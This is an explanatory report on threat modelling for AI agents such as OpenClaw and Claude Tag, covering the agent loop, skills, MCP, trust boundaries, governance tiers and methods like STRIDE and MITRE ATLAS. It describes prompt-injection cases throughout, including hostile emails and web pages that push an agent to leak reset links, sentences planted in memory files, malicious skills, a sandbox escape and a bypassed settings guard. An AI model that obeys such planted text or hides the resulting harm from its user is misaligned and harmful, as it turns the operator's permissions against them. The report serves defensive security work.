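# Threat models for AI agents on open platforms and in closed enterprise systems

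## What an agent is and what a threat model describes

An AI agent is a language model (software that takes in text and produces text) running in a loop with tools, so that it plans, acts, reads the result and continues. The tools are software functions that can, for example, send an email, search the web or run a command on a computer. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls its settings and permissions. A threat model is a structured account of what the operator needs to protect, who might attack it, which routes they could use, and what the operator does about each route.

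In an open deployment, unknown people can supply an agent's messages, its add-on instructions or the services it connects to. In a closed deployment, a single organisation decides who may use the agent, what it may install and what it may connect to. How much this difference matters for security is unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency, asked developers and security researchers how threats vary with factors such as internal or external deployment in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It set aside the weaknesses that agents share with all software, such as faulty login checks, and asked about the risks that come from having a model inside the system.

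### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys open-source agents and presents the loop they share as an algorithm. Its example is a user who asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet.

The loop waits for an event, which may be a chat message, a call from a web service or a timer going off. A gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. The runtime, the conventional program around the model, then assembles a system prompt. This block of text contains the agent's identity, relevant memories (here, the user's location), the recent conversation, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. The runtime puts the system prompt and the user's message into a list and sends the list to the model.

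The model returns more text. If that text is formatted as a tool call, such as a request to a weather service with a place and a date, the runtime executes the call and appends the result to the list. The model then receives the longer list, and its next output may be a call that writes the figures to a file. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps. The runtime then sends a final message back through the gateway.

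The model only emits text, and the runtime carries out any tool calls in that text with whatever permissions the operator has given it. An attacker who can influence the text can therefore use those permissions without having a password.

### Why any text may act as a command

Most software keeps commands and data apart. If a visitor types a database command into the name field of a well-built web form, the database stores the text without executing it. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the operator's rules, the user's request, the contents of a web page and the output of a tool as one sequence of text, called its context, and infers from the wording which parts call for action.

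Suppose the weather page in the example also contained a line telling the reader to email the user's address book to an attacker. That line would enter the list as part of a tool result, a few lines below the real request. If the model then called the email tool, the runtime would have no obvious reason to refuse. Text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the text is in content that the agent reads, as it is here.

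Developers try to restore the separation by labelling which text comes from the operator and training models to give it priority, an approach that NIST lists as "instruction hierarchy". This makes the model more likely to follow the right party but does not compel it to. Safety rules that an operator writes into the agent's instructions do not compel it either, because only the model applies them, as Pirch and colleagues point out, and later text can override them. All four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted text into a single shared context, including one whose developers had made security a main aim and one that wraps an existing agent in a restricted runtime. An operating system, by contrast, gives each running program its own memory so that one cannot interfere with another.

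A shared context makes an attack possible but not certain. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents. Many attempts worked, but the agents recognised one malicious message, broadcast to several of them, as a policy violation. How often injections succeed depends on the model and the wording, and an operator cannot determine the success rate by reading the code.

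### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the best-known agent of the open kind, is a free, open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published its first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It was then called CLAWDIS, Clawdbot and Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By May it had more than 360,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, making it the site's sixth most-starred project. It also had, by Pirch and colleagues' count, over 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, 5 of them critical and 41 of high severity. Popular projects attract people who look for flaws, so this count is weak evidence of how OpenClaw compares with agents that fewer people have examined.

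OpenClaw 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. It changed the installation process, memory, skills, automations, plugins and security features, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Some details of the spring findings may no longer hold.

OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the gateway at the centre of the system as a single long-running program that manages every messaging connection, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Phones and other computers can join as "nodes", usually after the operator approves them, and a node can give the agent access to its camera, location or screen recordings.

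The agent's character and standing instructions are stored in a folder of plain text files called the workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona and its limits, and USER.md the operator's preferences. Long-term memory goes into MEMORY.md, and each day has a separate log. The runtime loads the main files into the context at the start of every session. No one compiles or checks them first, as Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains, so editing the text changes the agent's behaviour.

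The agent can rewrite these files, including its own operating instructions, which is how it learns its operator's habits through conversation. A prompt injection can therefore outlast the message that carried it. If the agent copies an attacker's sentence into AGENTS.md, that sentence returns in every later session with the same authority as an instruction from the operator.

OpenClaw keeps passwords and access keys in a separate folder from the agent's workspace, but the workspace is only the default location for the agent's file tools. The tools can reach other files on the machine unless the operator turns on sandboxing, which confines them to a sealed-off area. The agent can also run shell commands, typed instructions that control the computer directly. In the default set-up for a single trusted operator, it runs them without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes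 this default as intentional. Shapira and colleagues avoided the exposure by giving each agent its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) with none of their personal files on it.

Some runs start without any message. In the version of OpenClaw Shapira and colleagues used in February 2026, a "heartbeat" woke the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and separate timed jobs handled tasks such as a morning briefing. OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat. According to its *Heartbeat migration*, setup now creates one ordinary scheduled job, the "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes by default. Scheduled runs matter to a threat model because the agent may read hostile text when nobody is watching. In practice, however, Shapira and colleagues found that the early agents' scheduled tasks frequently failed to fire and that people initiated most of what the agents did.

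### Skills, ClawHub and MCP

Operators extend an agent mainly through skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Its only required file, SKILL.md, starts with a short header that names the skill and describes what it does, followed by instructions in ordinary prose.

A skill enters the context in stages. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* illustrates this with a skill for handling PDF documents. At startup, the runtime loads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a user asks for help with a PDF, the agent loads the full SKILL.md, and if the task involves filling in a form, it also loads forms.md. Staging saves space, since a long skill takes up almost none of the context until it is needed. The skill's folder also contains a script that extracts the form fields from a PDF.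 The agent can run this script without loading its code into the context, so it can execute code that the model has not read.

A skill describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the actual tool calls when it uses the skill. Pirch and colleagues describe the idea that a skill is a fixed procedure as a common misconception. The same skill can lead to different actions with a different model, task or surrounding text. Someone who reads every line of a skill before installing it may therefore still not know exactly what the agent will do with it.

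ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry of skills, and installing one takes a single command. The listing for one skill, *Agent Memory Architecture*, carries a notice that a security scan found "sensitive or high-impact capabilities" and that readers should review the results. The skill deals with SOUL.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md, the files that steer the agent, and it comes from a publisher most operators don't know. The notice doesn't show that this skill is harmful, but some publishers do upload malicious skills.

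The format has spread far beyond OpenClaw. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. On 22 October 2026 the company gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms support the format, and that 1 million skills have been published and nearly 280 million installed. Jones writes in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement, that a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide the standard. Security guidance for people who write and install skills was still only an item on Anthropic's proposed roadmap. The company had earlier advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others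 thoroughly, which is demanding when anyone can add to the catalogue.

Agents also gain abilities by connecting to outside services, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents. It sends the runtime a list of its tools, the model's output names one to use, and the result enters the context like any other tool result. MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers when Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. Unlike a skill, which is a set of files that stays the same until someone updates it, an MCP server may run on a stranger's computer, and its owner can change its answers at any time.

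### The parts of a threat model

Threat models come in many formats, with several named methods for producing them, but most have the same few parts. The table shows these parts for a simple agent that reads its operator's email, writes a summary every morning and can send replies.

| Part | What it means | The email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something whose loss, exposure or misuse would hurt the operator | The contents of the mailbox, including password-reset links; the power to send mail in the operator's name |
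| Adversary | Someone with a reason to attack | A fraudster who knows the operator's address |
| Capability | What the adversary can and cannot do | Can send the mailbox any text; has no password and no access to the agent's settings |
| Entry point | Where the adversary's input gets into the system | The subject, body and attachments of an incoming message |
| Trust boundary | A point where data or commands pass between parties that are trusted differently | The step at which the runtime puts a stranger's message into the context, next to the operator's instructions |
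| Remaining risk | What can still go wrong once the controls are in place | The operator approves a harmful reply without reading it; a planted sentence distorts the summary |

Together, the rows describe an attack. The fraudster sends a message asking whoever processes it to forward the latest password-reset link. The morning run places that message in the context, and the model's output calls the email tool, which sends the link. The agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The last row assumes that the agent may only draft replies and that the operator must approve each one. This control blocks the automatic theft and leaves two smaller problems, which the operator can accept or work on further.

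The answers depend heavily on what else the agent can do. If the same agent could also run shell commands, the fraudster's capability and entry point would not change, but the blast radius (everything an attacker can reach or damage once the agent is compromised) would grow from one mailbox to the whole computer.

A threat model also defines who is responsible for what. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, so each gateway should serve a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. The project therefore closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses its access rules, logins or sandbox. The email attack would probably fall into this class, leaving the operator to deal with it.

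OpenClaw advises operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and only then to rely on the model, assuming that someone will manipulate it. The reasoning is that most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Checking identities stops strangers from messaging the agent directly, but it does little to protect the email agent, because the operator's own scheduled job fetches the hostile text and the fraudster never contacts the gateway.

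A typical closed system, such as a company's internal help-desk agent, narrows most of these routes. Only signed-in employees can message the agent, and its tools may reach only the ticket system. Administrators choose its skills. The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms* describes a similar arrangement for Anthropic's business plans, where administrators manage skills centrally and push them to every user. But an employee can still paste a stranger's email into a ticket, and the model will read it in the same context as the company's instructions.

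## Working out how open a deployment is

The help-desk agent accepts messages only from signed-in employees, but a stranger's email can still reach its model through a ticket. Operators often close one route and leave another open, because openness is a set of separate choices. The choice of product doesn't settle them. The same OpenClaw software can serve one person or a whole team, and OpenClaw's *Team setup* describes team operation as "configuration, not a separate edition".

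Someone writing a threat model can ask five questions of any deployment:

1. Who can send the agent text?
2. Who can publish what it installs?
3. Which outside services does it connect to?
4. Who runs and updates the host, meaning the machine the agent runs on?
5. Who governs the other agents it deals with?

If a deployment has unknown senders, publishers or services, it is open in that respect. The questions about the host and other agents are mainly for working out who can fix a weakness once somebody finds it.

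### Text, skills and services

OpenClaw has four settings for direct messages. Under "pairing", the default on most chat channels, an unknown sender receives a short code, and the gateway ignores the message until the operator approves the sender. "Allowlist" blocks anyone not on a list, "open" admits everyone, and "disabled" turns direct messages off. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a few workplace chat channels instead trust every workspace member by default, so an operator should check the actual setting.

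These settings control who can start a run, but other people's words can still enter the agent's context. If an approved member of a group chat mentions the agent in a reply to a stranger's post, OpenClaw by default passes the quoted post to the model along with the reply. Web pages, attachments and pasted logs also carry strangers' text, even when only the owner can message the agent. An answer to the question about text should therefore cover both who can start a run and who writes what the agent reads.

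The question about publishers also covers changes made after installation. OpenClaw can reload skills during a session, so an edit to SKILL.md can take effect on the agent's next turn. Anyone who can write to a skill's folder is in effect one of its publishers, and the project advises operators to treat these folders as trusted code. On a team's gateway, members can create or import personal skills without permission to change the shared configuration, so an operator may be wrong to assume that only administrators choose the skills.

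For outside services, the main question is whether anyone keeps a list of permitted ones. Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent that works inside the workplace chat app Slack, is closed in this respect because it blocks outbound traffic to any host that an administrator has not allowed, according to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*. A permitted service can still deliver hostile text. Microsoft's security guidance from February 2026 gives the example of Moltbook, a platform where agents post and read one another's posts. Agents may check it on a schedule, so one malicious post can reach many of them.

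### One trust boundary per gateway

It matters who can message a tool-enabled agent because everyone who can do so shares its authority. OpenClaw therefore allows only one trust boundary per gateway, and people who might attack each other need separate gateways.

Once the gateway admits a sender, the runtime executes the model's tool calls with the agent's own accounts and keys, no matter whose message prompted them. Suppose a company puts an agent in its Slack workspace and gives it access to a folder of salary records so that the finance manager can ask questions about them. Any colleague who can message the agent can ask for the same records. The model might refuse, but if it calls the file tool, the tool will return them.

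Some OpenClaw features look like barriers between users but are not. A session key, for instance, only routes a message to the right conversation. By default, an unsandboxed agent with tools can read the transcripts of every session on the gateway, including other people's. Operators can assign roles, such as a guest role that must work in a sandbox, but *Team setup* describes these as guardrails for colleagues rather than isolation between adversaries. The project accepts a shared company agent if everyone using it belongs to the same trust boundary and the agent does only business work. The agent should run on a dedicated machine with no personal accounts signed in.

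Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) describes shared authority like OpenClaw's in Claude Tag, Anthropic's managed product. In a shared channel, Claude Tag acts through an "access bundle", a set of credentials that an administrator attaches to the channel or workspace. Anthropic confirms that anyone in the channel gets the same capability. Most Slack workspaces let any member join a public channel, so who can use the credentials depends on the rules for joining. Slack's own GitHub integration instead uses each person's GitHub login and shows only what that person may see.

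Anthropic disables Claude Tag by default in any channel that includes a Slack guest, and companies can also restrict the agent to members of their Claude organisation. In direct messages, the agent uses the sender's own account. The online note *Claude Tag* describes a later change that also lets people use their own connections for requests they make in a channel. Tenable, a security company, recommends such per-user access where the task allows it. Long-running jobs that belong to a team are harder to tie to one person's login.

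### Managed platforms and self-hosted runtimes

OpenClaw's rule concerns who uses an agent, while Microsoft distinguishes managed platforms from self-hosted runtimes by who maintains the software. On a managed platform, the vendor runs and updates the agent. The customer's main job is to decide which identities and connectors the agent may use and what data it may reach. With a self-hosted runtime such as OpenClaw, the organisation is also responsible for the machine, the plugins and the agent's stored state, so it has to find any instructions that someone plants in the agent's memory.

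Microsoft concludes that people should not run OpenClaw on a standard work or personal computer and that anyone evaluating it should isolate it. Microsoft sells managed agents and the security tools its guidance recommends, and it wrote that guidance six months before OpenClaw 2.0. Its list of who is responsible for what applies to both OpenClaw 2.0 and the earlier version.

Some operators have a third party host OpenClaw for them. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental system that gives each customer a complete instance in its own container, with separate credentials and storage. This protects customers from one another but not from the host's administrator, who can read their data and access keys. Each instance still has one trust boundary, even if the host uses stronger containers or virtual machines.

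Whether an agent is managed or self-hosted doesn't determine how open it is. Claude Tag in a public channel runs on managed software but takes requests from anyone who joins. An OpenClaw gateway with one user, no public skills and a short list of permitted services is self-hosted, but few strangers can reach it.

### Three tiers of governance

The remaining question is who governs the other agents in a conversation. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which released it in August as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication.

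| Tier | What binds the agents | Basis for trust | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | That organisation, across the whole system |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a common set of rules | An agreement or a shared platform vouches for the participants | Each organisation for its own agents; the agreement and the platform for what passes between them |
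| Open environments | No central authority; some participants may adopt voluntary standards | Verification, or none | Each organisation for its own agents; the rest needs collective action |

The same control becomes less effective with each more open tier. An insurer whose triage agent passes claims to its own assessment agent can replace free text with fixed fields, such as claim number, policy number and amount, and reject any message with a missing field. If the assessment agent belongs to another company, a shared platform can enforce the same format, but the two companies may interpret a field such as "deadline" differently until their agreement defines it. With an unknown agent on the internet, the insurer can reject messages that don't fit the format, but it cannot make the other side adopt it. The insurer also may not be able to find out who runs the agent, because no widely trusted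 body yet issues identities to agents.

An organisation that uses a vendor's model still falls under singular governance, because Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. This separates the question about the host from the question about other agents. Their tiers cover only failures that arise between agents. An agent that never interacts with another can still install a malicious skill or read a hostile web page, so the tier alone does not measure openness.

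Reid and colleagues warn that operators may mistakenly place a system in the singular tier because they built it to deal with people. Suppose a retailer builds a service agent to answer customers' typed questions, and a customer sends a personal agent to ask for a refund. The system now includes an agent the retailer does not govern, even though the retailer has changed nothing. If the customer has accepted the retailer's terms and can be relied on to keep them, the interaction falls under federated governance. If the customer is anonymous, the interaction belongs in the open tier.

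This warning does not fit well with another claim in the report, that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. In the refund example, the customer causes the change, and the retailer chose only to serve the public. The retailer also cannot reliably detect the change. A separate entrance for agents would not stop an undeclared agent from using the human one, and capable agents increasingly solve the puzzles websites use to check for humans.

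Card payments are further along in identifying agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise when an agent made a purchase. For an ordinary support page, it is safer to assume from the start that some customers are agents.

### Three deployments

The table covers three typical deployments: an agent that an insurer's staff use to process claims, one that a retailer offers to the public, and an OpenClaw agent, with skills from ClawHub, that an employee has installed on a work laptop.

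| Question | Internal claims agent | Public customer-service agent | Personal agent on a work laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send it text? | Partly open: only staff start a run, but claimants write the documents | Open: anyone who visits the website | Partly open: only the owner can message it, but it reads email and web pages |
| Who can publish what it installs? | Closed: the insurer's developers | Closed: the retailer and its supplier | Open: any publisher on ClawHub |
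| Which outside services does it connect to? | Closed: the insurer's own policy and payment systems | Closed: the retailer's catalogue and order records | Open: whatever the owner or a skill connects |
| Who runs and updates the host? | The insurer's IT department | A vendor, under contract | Split: the company manages the laptop, the employee runs the agent |
| Who governs the agents it deals with? | The insurer, unless a claimant or supplier uses an agent | No common authority for anonymous visitors; terms of use for trusted account holders | Usually there are none; no common authority if it joins Moltbook |

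The claims agent is the most closed of the three, but a claimant can still hide an instruction in a repair invoice. Vetting skills and restricting services more tightly would not keep that invoice out. Reid and colleagues place claims agents in all three tiers, so the label "claims agent" is too broad to classify. An internal pipeline falls under singular governance, a service for customers who have accepted its terms falls under federated governance, and a system that receives documents an unknown agent may have written falls in the open tier.

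The customer-service agent takes text from anyone, which is tolerable if it can do very little. For this kind of deployment, Reid and colleagues suggest few tools, narrow goals and fixed procedures. They give Buddy, an agent from the Australian hardware chain Bunnings, as one example, listing it among systems that give standard answers or help customers choose products. All five questions could have the same answers for another agent that can also issue refunds or change account details. An attacker could reach that agent in the same ways and gain much more, so the threat model needs to include the agent's permissions as well as its openness.

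The employee and the employer may reach opposite conclusions about how open the agent on the laptop is. It seems private to the employee, who is the only person able to message it, and this fits OpenClaw's rule of one boundary per gateway. The company sees it as open because strangers' code is running on a machine that holds company credentials. Both are correct, since the employee is judging who can message the agent and the company is judging whose code runs on the machine. The company's answer matters more for its threat model because a compromised agent could reach its accounts.

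### Signs of a wrong classification

The `openclaw security audit` command in OpenClaw warns the operator when the settings suggest that several people use an agent meant for one, for example when the operator has configured group chats or a rule that admits every sender. The command cannot detect whether those people trust one another, so a well-run team may see the warning too. The team can suppress it, but later reports will include a notice that someone has filtered the findings.

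In Claude Tag, a mismatch between a channel's members and its credentials is the sign that a company has treated the agent as more closed than it is. For example, a new employee might be able to join a public channel and immediately query a restricted code repository. Tenable recommends reviewing a channel's membership and credentials together.

The claims and customer-service agents have no equivalent check, and their operators may notice the mistake only from the traffic. Reid and colleagues expect untested behaviour and compatibility problems when agents replace the people a system was built for. Requests that arrive faster than anyone could type would suggest that agents are already using the service. An invoice with instructions addressed to an AI reader would show that outsiders are trying to steer the claims agent, even if they aren't on the list of permitted users.

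A company can look for agents on work laptops directly. Microsoft's guidance includes a search of the past 30 days of process records for "openclaw" and two of its former names, "moltbot" and "clawdbot". Another search finds commands that install skills from ClawHub and lists the skills on the fewest devices first, since a rare skill is less likely to be approved. If either search finds a machine outside an approved trial, the company has a self-hosted agent that its threat model may not cover. Both searches rely on names, so they would miss a different agent or a renamed copy of OpenClaw.

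## Choosing a threat-modelling method

Once an analyst knows how open a deployment is, they list what can go wrong. Some threat-modelling methods start from a diagram of the system, and others from a catalogue of known attacks. A few are tests that take minutes. Different methods produce different lists for the same agent, so the choice of method affects which threats an operator notices.

### Data-flow diagrams with STRIDE

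A data-flow diagram shows the people and outside systems that exchange data with the software, the programs that process the data and the places that store it. Arrows show the data moving between them. The analyst marks the trust boundaries that the arrows cross, then checks each part of the diagram against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. The table applies STRIDE to the email agent from the first section.

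| Kind of threat | Meaning | The email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster writes from an address that resembles a colleague's |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An email plants a sentence in the agent's memory |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | The log shows a reply but not whose text prompted it |
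| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | The agent forwards a password-reset link |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | Thousands of messages use up the operator's model budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A stranger's text directs tools that only the operator may use |

The result is a list of threats, each tied to a particular arrow, that someone can check one by one. The method works best when each program on the diagram does a fixed job, but a model's output depends on everything in its context, so text that enters by one arrow can affect what leaves by any other. Prompt injection also doesn't fit neatly into the six categories. The fraudster's email is an ordinary message that nobody has tampered with, yet it can lead to an elevation of privilege.

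An analyst can partly correct for this by drawing the agent's context as a single process that all the incoming arrows enter. Each outgoing tool call is then only as trustworthy as the least trusted text in the context. But STRIDE still has no category for damage an agent causes by misreading an honest request.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. It groups them by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. For each tactic, it lists the techniques attackers use, with case studies and suggested mitigations. The analyst works through the catalogue to identify which techniques could succeed against the system being assessed.

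MITRE (2026) applied ATLAS to four OpenClaw cases in February. In one, a researcher built a link to a web page that attacked anyone who clicked it. The page sent a forged request to the gateway on the victim's machine, changed the agent's settings and escaped the sandbox, letting the attacker run commands on the host. ATLAS divides the attack into three steps, which are a malicious link, a change to the agent's configuration and an escape to the host. Stopping any one of them would stop the attack, but MITRE listed the mitigations for all three as under investigation.

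ATLAS also records how mature a technique is. "Demonstrated" means researchers have shown it working, and "realized" means attackers have used it in real incidents. MITRE rated compromised AI software, including skills, as realized. These ratings give an analyst some evidence about likelihood, which STRIDE does not provide.

MITRE reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", though other agents with skills and a writable memory probably share many of the weaknesses behind them. A catalogue of attack techniques lags behind new attacks, because someone has to find and report each one first. It also doesn't cover the details of the operator's own system, such as which colleagues share a gateway or what a stolen key would give access to.

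### MAESTRO and the OWASP list

MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, the data, the agent framework, the infrastructure, monitoring and evaluation, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of plugins and other agents. The analyst lists the threats in each layer. Huang, who devised the method, applied it to OpenClaw's code in *OpenClaw Threat Model* (2026) and listed more than 35 threats, most with the source files involved.

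The monitoring layer adds the most to the other methods. Huang recorded that OpenClaw could not detect unusual behaviour while the agent was running and had no regular adversarial testing. An analyst working from arrows on a diagram or techniques in a catalogue can easily overlook a missing defence.

Dividing the system into layers also splits single attacks across layers. Huang lists malicious skills twice, as "skill code injection" in the data layer, rated critical, and as "skill registry poisoning" in the ecosystem layer, rated medium. A team responsible for only one layer could therefore misjudge the priority. His mitigations also include both features he found in the code and ones the project "should" add, such as signatures on skills, so an operator has to check which exist.

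The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a checklist from a non-profit best known for its list of common website flaws. OWASP published the agentic version in December 2025. Its ten entries are:

- goal hijacking
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply-chain weaknesses
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
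- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

The list gives a company and its suppliers common names for problems and helps a reviewer notice omissions, but it does not show how an attack unfolds. A poisoned invoice could lead to goal hijacking, then tool misuse, then privilege abuse, and a reviewer who checks each entry separately may miss that one document causes all three.

### Two short tests

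In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of them blocks that theft. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) found all three in OpenClaw, whose shell commands alone offer many ways to send data out.

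The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent can also delete files or pay a false invoice without sending any data out. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, widens the third condition to include such actions. Under this rule, an agent should do no more than two of the following in one session: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it, or the operator should have another reliable way to validate its actions.

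The two tests can give different results for the insurer's claims agent. It reads claimants' documents and holds customer data, but it connects only to the insurer's own systems. It passes the trifecta test if it cannot send messages outside the company. But if it can start a payment, it meets all three of Meta's conditions despite its closed list of services, and a person should approve its actions.

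A rule that applies per session can miss untrusted content stored in memory. A sentence planted in MEMORY.md on Monday is still in the context on Tuesday, even if Tuesday's session takes in no outside content. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes a delayed attack of this kind, in which instructions from a forwarded message are still available a week later. Operators may also forget to count an installed skill as untrusted content because they chose it themselves.

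An agent with only two of the three properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that takes text from strangers and can edit a public website could deface the site without access to any private data.

### OpenClaw's published threat model

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* combines a data-flow diagram with ATLAS and lists 22 threats. The diagram has five trust boundaries:

1. **Channel access.** The gateway checks senders through pairing, allowlists and logins.
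2. **Session isolation.** The gateway keeps conversations apart, and each agent has its own tool policy.
3. **Tool execution.** Commands run in a sandbox, or on the host under approval rules, and a filter blocks web requests to internal network addresses.
4. **External content.** The runtime puts markers around fetched pages and emails and adds a security notice.
5. **Supply chain.** ClawHub checks publishers' accounts and scans their skills.

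These five are checkpoints for data. None of them, not even session isolation, separates the people who share a gateway from one another, so the project's rule of one trust boundary per gateway still applies.

The Docker sandbox, the third boundary in the diagram, is off until the operator enables sandboxing, according to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*. The diagram labels it "default", but Docker is only the default type of sandbox once sandboxing is on. An operator who relied on the diagram alone could wrongly assume that the sandbox was already on.

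The model also lists six data flows:

| From | To | Data | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat channel | Gateway | User messages | Encryption in transit, sender allowlist |
| Gateway | Agent | Routed messages | Session isolation |
| Agent | Tools | Tool calls | Tool policy |
| Agent | Outside websites | Web requests | Block on internal addresses |
| ClawHub | Agent | Skill code | Moderation and scanning |
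| Agent | Chat channel | Replies | Output filtering |

The table has a row for the agent's request to a website but none for the page that comes back, which is the flow that carries an indirect injection. The fourth boundary covers that content, but an analyst who applied STRIDE to these six rows would miss the threat. The table also omits the agent's writes to its own memory and its traffic with MCP servers, even though MCP servers are in the model's scope.

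Each threat has its own entry with the current mitigations and the remaining risk. OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* covers malicious skills, *Execution (AML.TA0005)* covers indirect injection, and *Initial access (AML.TA0004)* covers the theft of tokens, the access keys that let the agent use other services. The next table compares the newest entries with the draft of 4 February 2026.

| Threat | Mitigation in February | Remaining risk in February | Mitigation now | Remaining risk now |
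|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | Check on the age of the publisher's GitHub account; flags for suspicious patterns | Critical: no sandbox, limited review | The account check plus code scanning, review by a language model and VirusTotal's malware scan | High: skills still run with the agent's privileges and no sandbox |
| Indirect injection | Markers around outside content and a security notice | High: the model may ignore them | Markers that are harder to forge, clean-up of disguised characters, the notice, and more resistant models | Depends on the model; an adaptive attacker can still wear the barrier down |
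| Token theft | File permissions | High: tokens in plain text | File permissions | High: tokens in plain text on disk |

The changes to the first threat improve detection. A harmful skill that gets past the scanners can still do as much damage as it could in February. Two of the new checks, the language-model review and VirusTotal, work only if the registry's operator has configured them.

The new rating for indirect injection came later than the other changes. The version of OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* online in July already had the stronger markers but still rated the remaining risk as high. The project now gives weight to the model's own resistance, citing a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks that found success rates of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and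 hid it from the user, so these figures leave out harm the user could see. OpenClaw also reports success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt to them. The rating therefore depends on both the model and how persistent an attacker the operator expects.

The risk matrix on the overview page does not yet match these entries. It still rates malicious skills as critical and indirect injection as high. The matrix is also inconsistent. It lists both credential theft through a skill and unauthorised command execution as having medium likelihood and critical impact, but rates the first as a critical risk and the second as high. Operators should treat these ratings as the maintainers' judgements and check the reasons in the individual entries.

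Some of the ATLAS labels also fit poorly. OpenClaw classifies token theft as "AI Model Inference API Access", but MITRE's February investigation used a more precise label that covers taking credentials from an agent's configuration. An analyst who looks up mitigations under OpenClaw's label could miss the relevant ones.

### How scope decides the result

The February draft, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026), stated that "nothing is explicitly out of scope", but according to the project's trust-model page, maintainers close reports that rely on prompt injection alone. The newest threat model still covers injection, but it refers readers to OpenClaw's *Security Policy* for which reports count as vulnerabilities. The *Security Policy* also excludes both exposure to the public internet and gateways shared by operators who distrust one another.

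The project's reason is that the model "is not a trusted principal", meaning that the system's security should not depend on the model's decisions. The maintainers treat the logins, tool policy, sandbox and command approvals around the model as the security boundaries. On this view, an agent hijacked by prompt injection has not crossed a boundary if it uses only the tools its operator gave it, and OpenClaw's code contains no specific fault to fix. The exclusion also saves the maintainers work, since the project receives many AI-generated reports and has no budget to pay for them.

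Injection does count when it defeats one of those boundaries. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, carries an OpenClaw advisory about a guard that was supposed to stop the model from changing protected settings. The guard used a hand-written list that did not cover settings added to the software later. A manipulated model with access to the owner's gateway tool could change how commands ran or where credentials went, and the changes could survive a restart.

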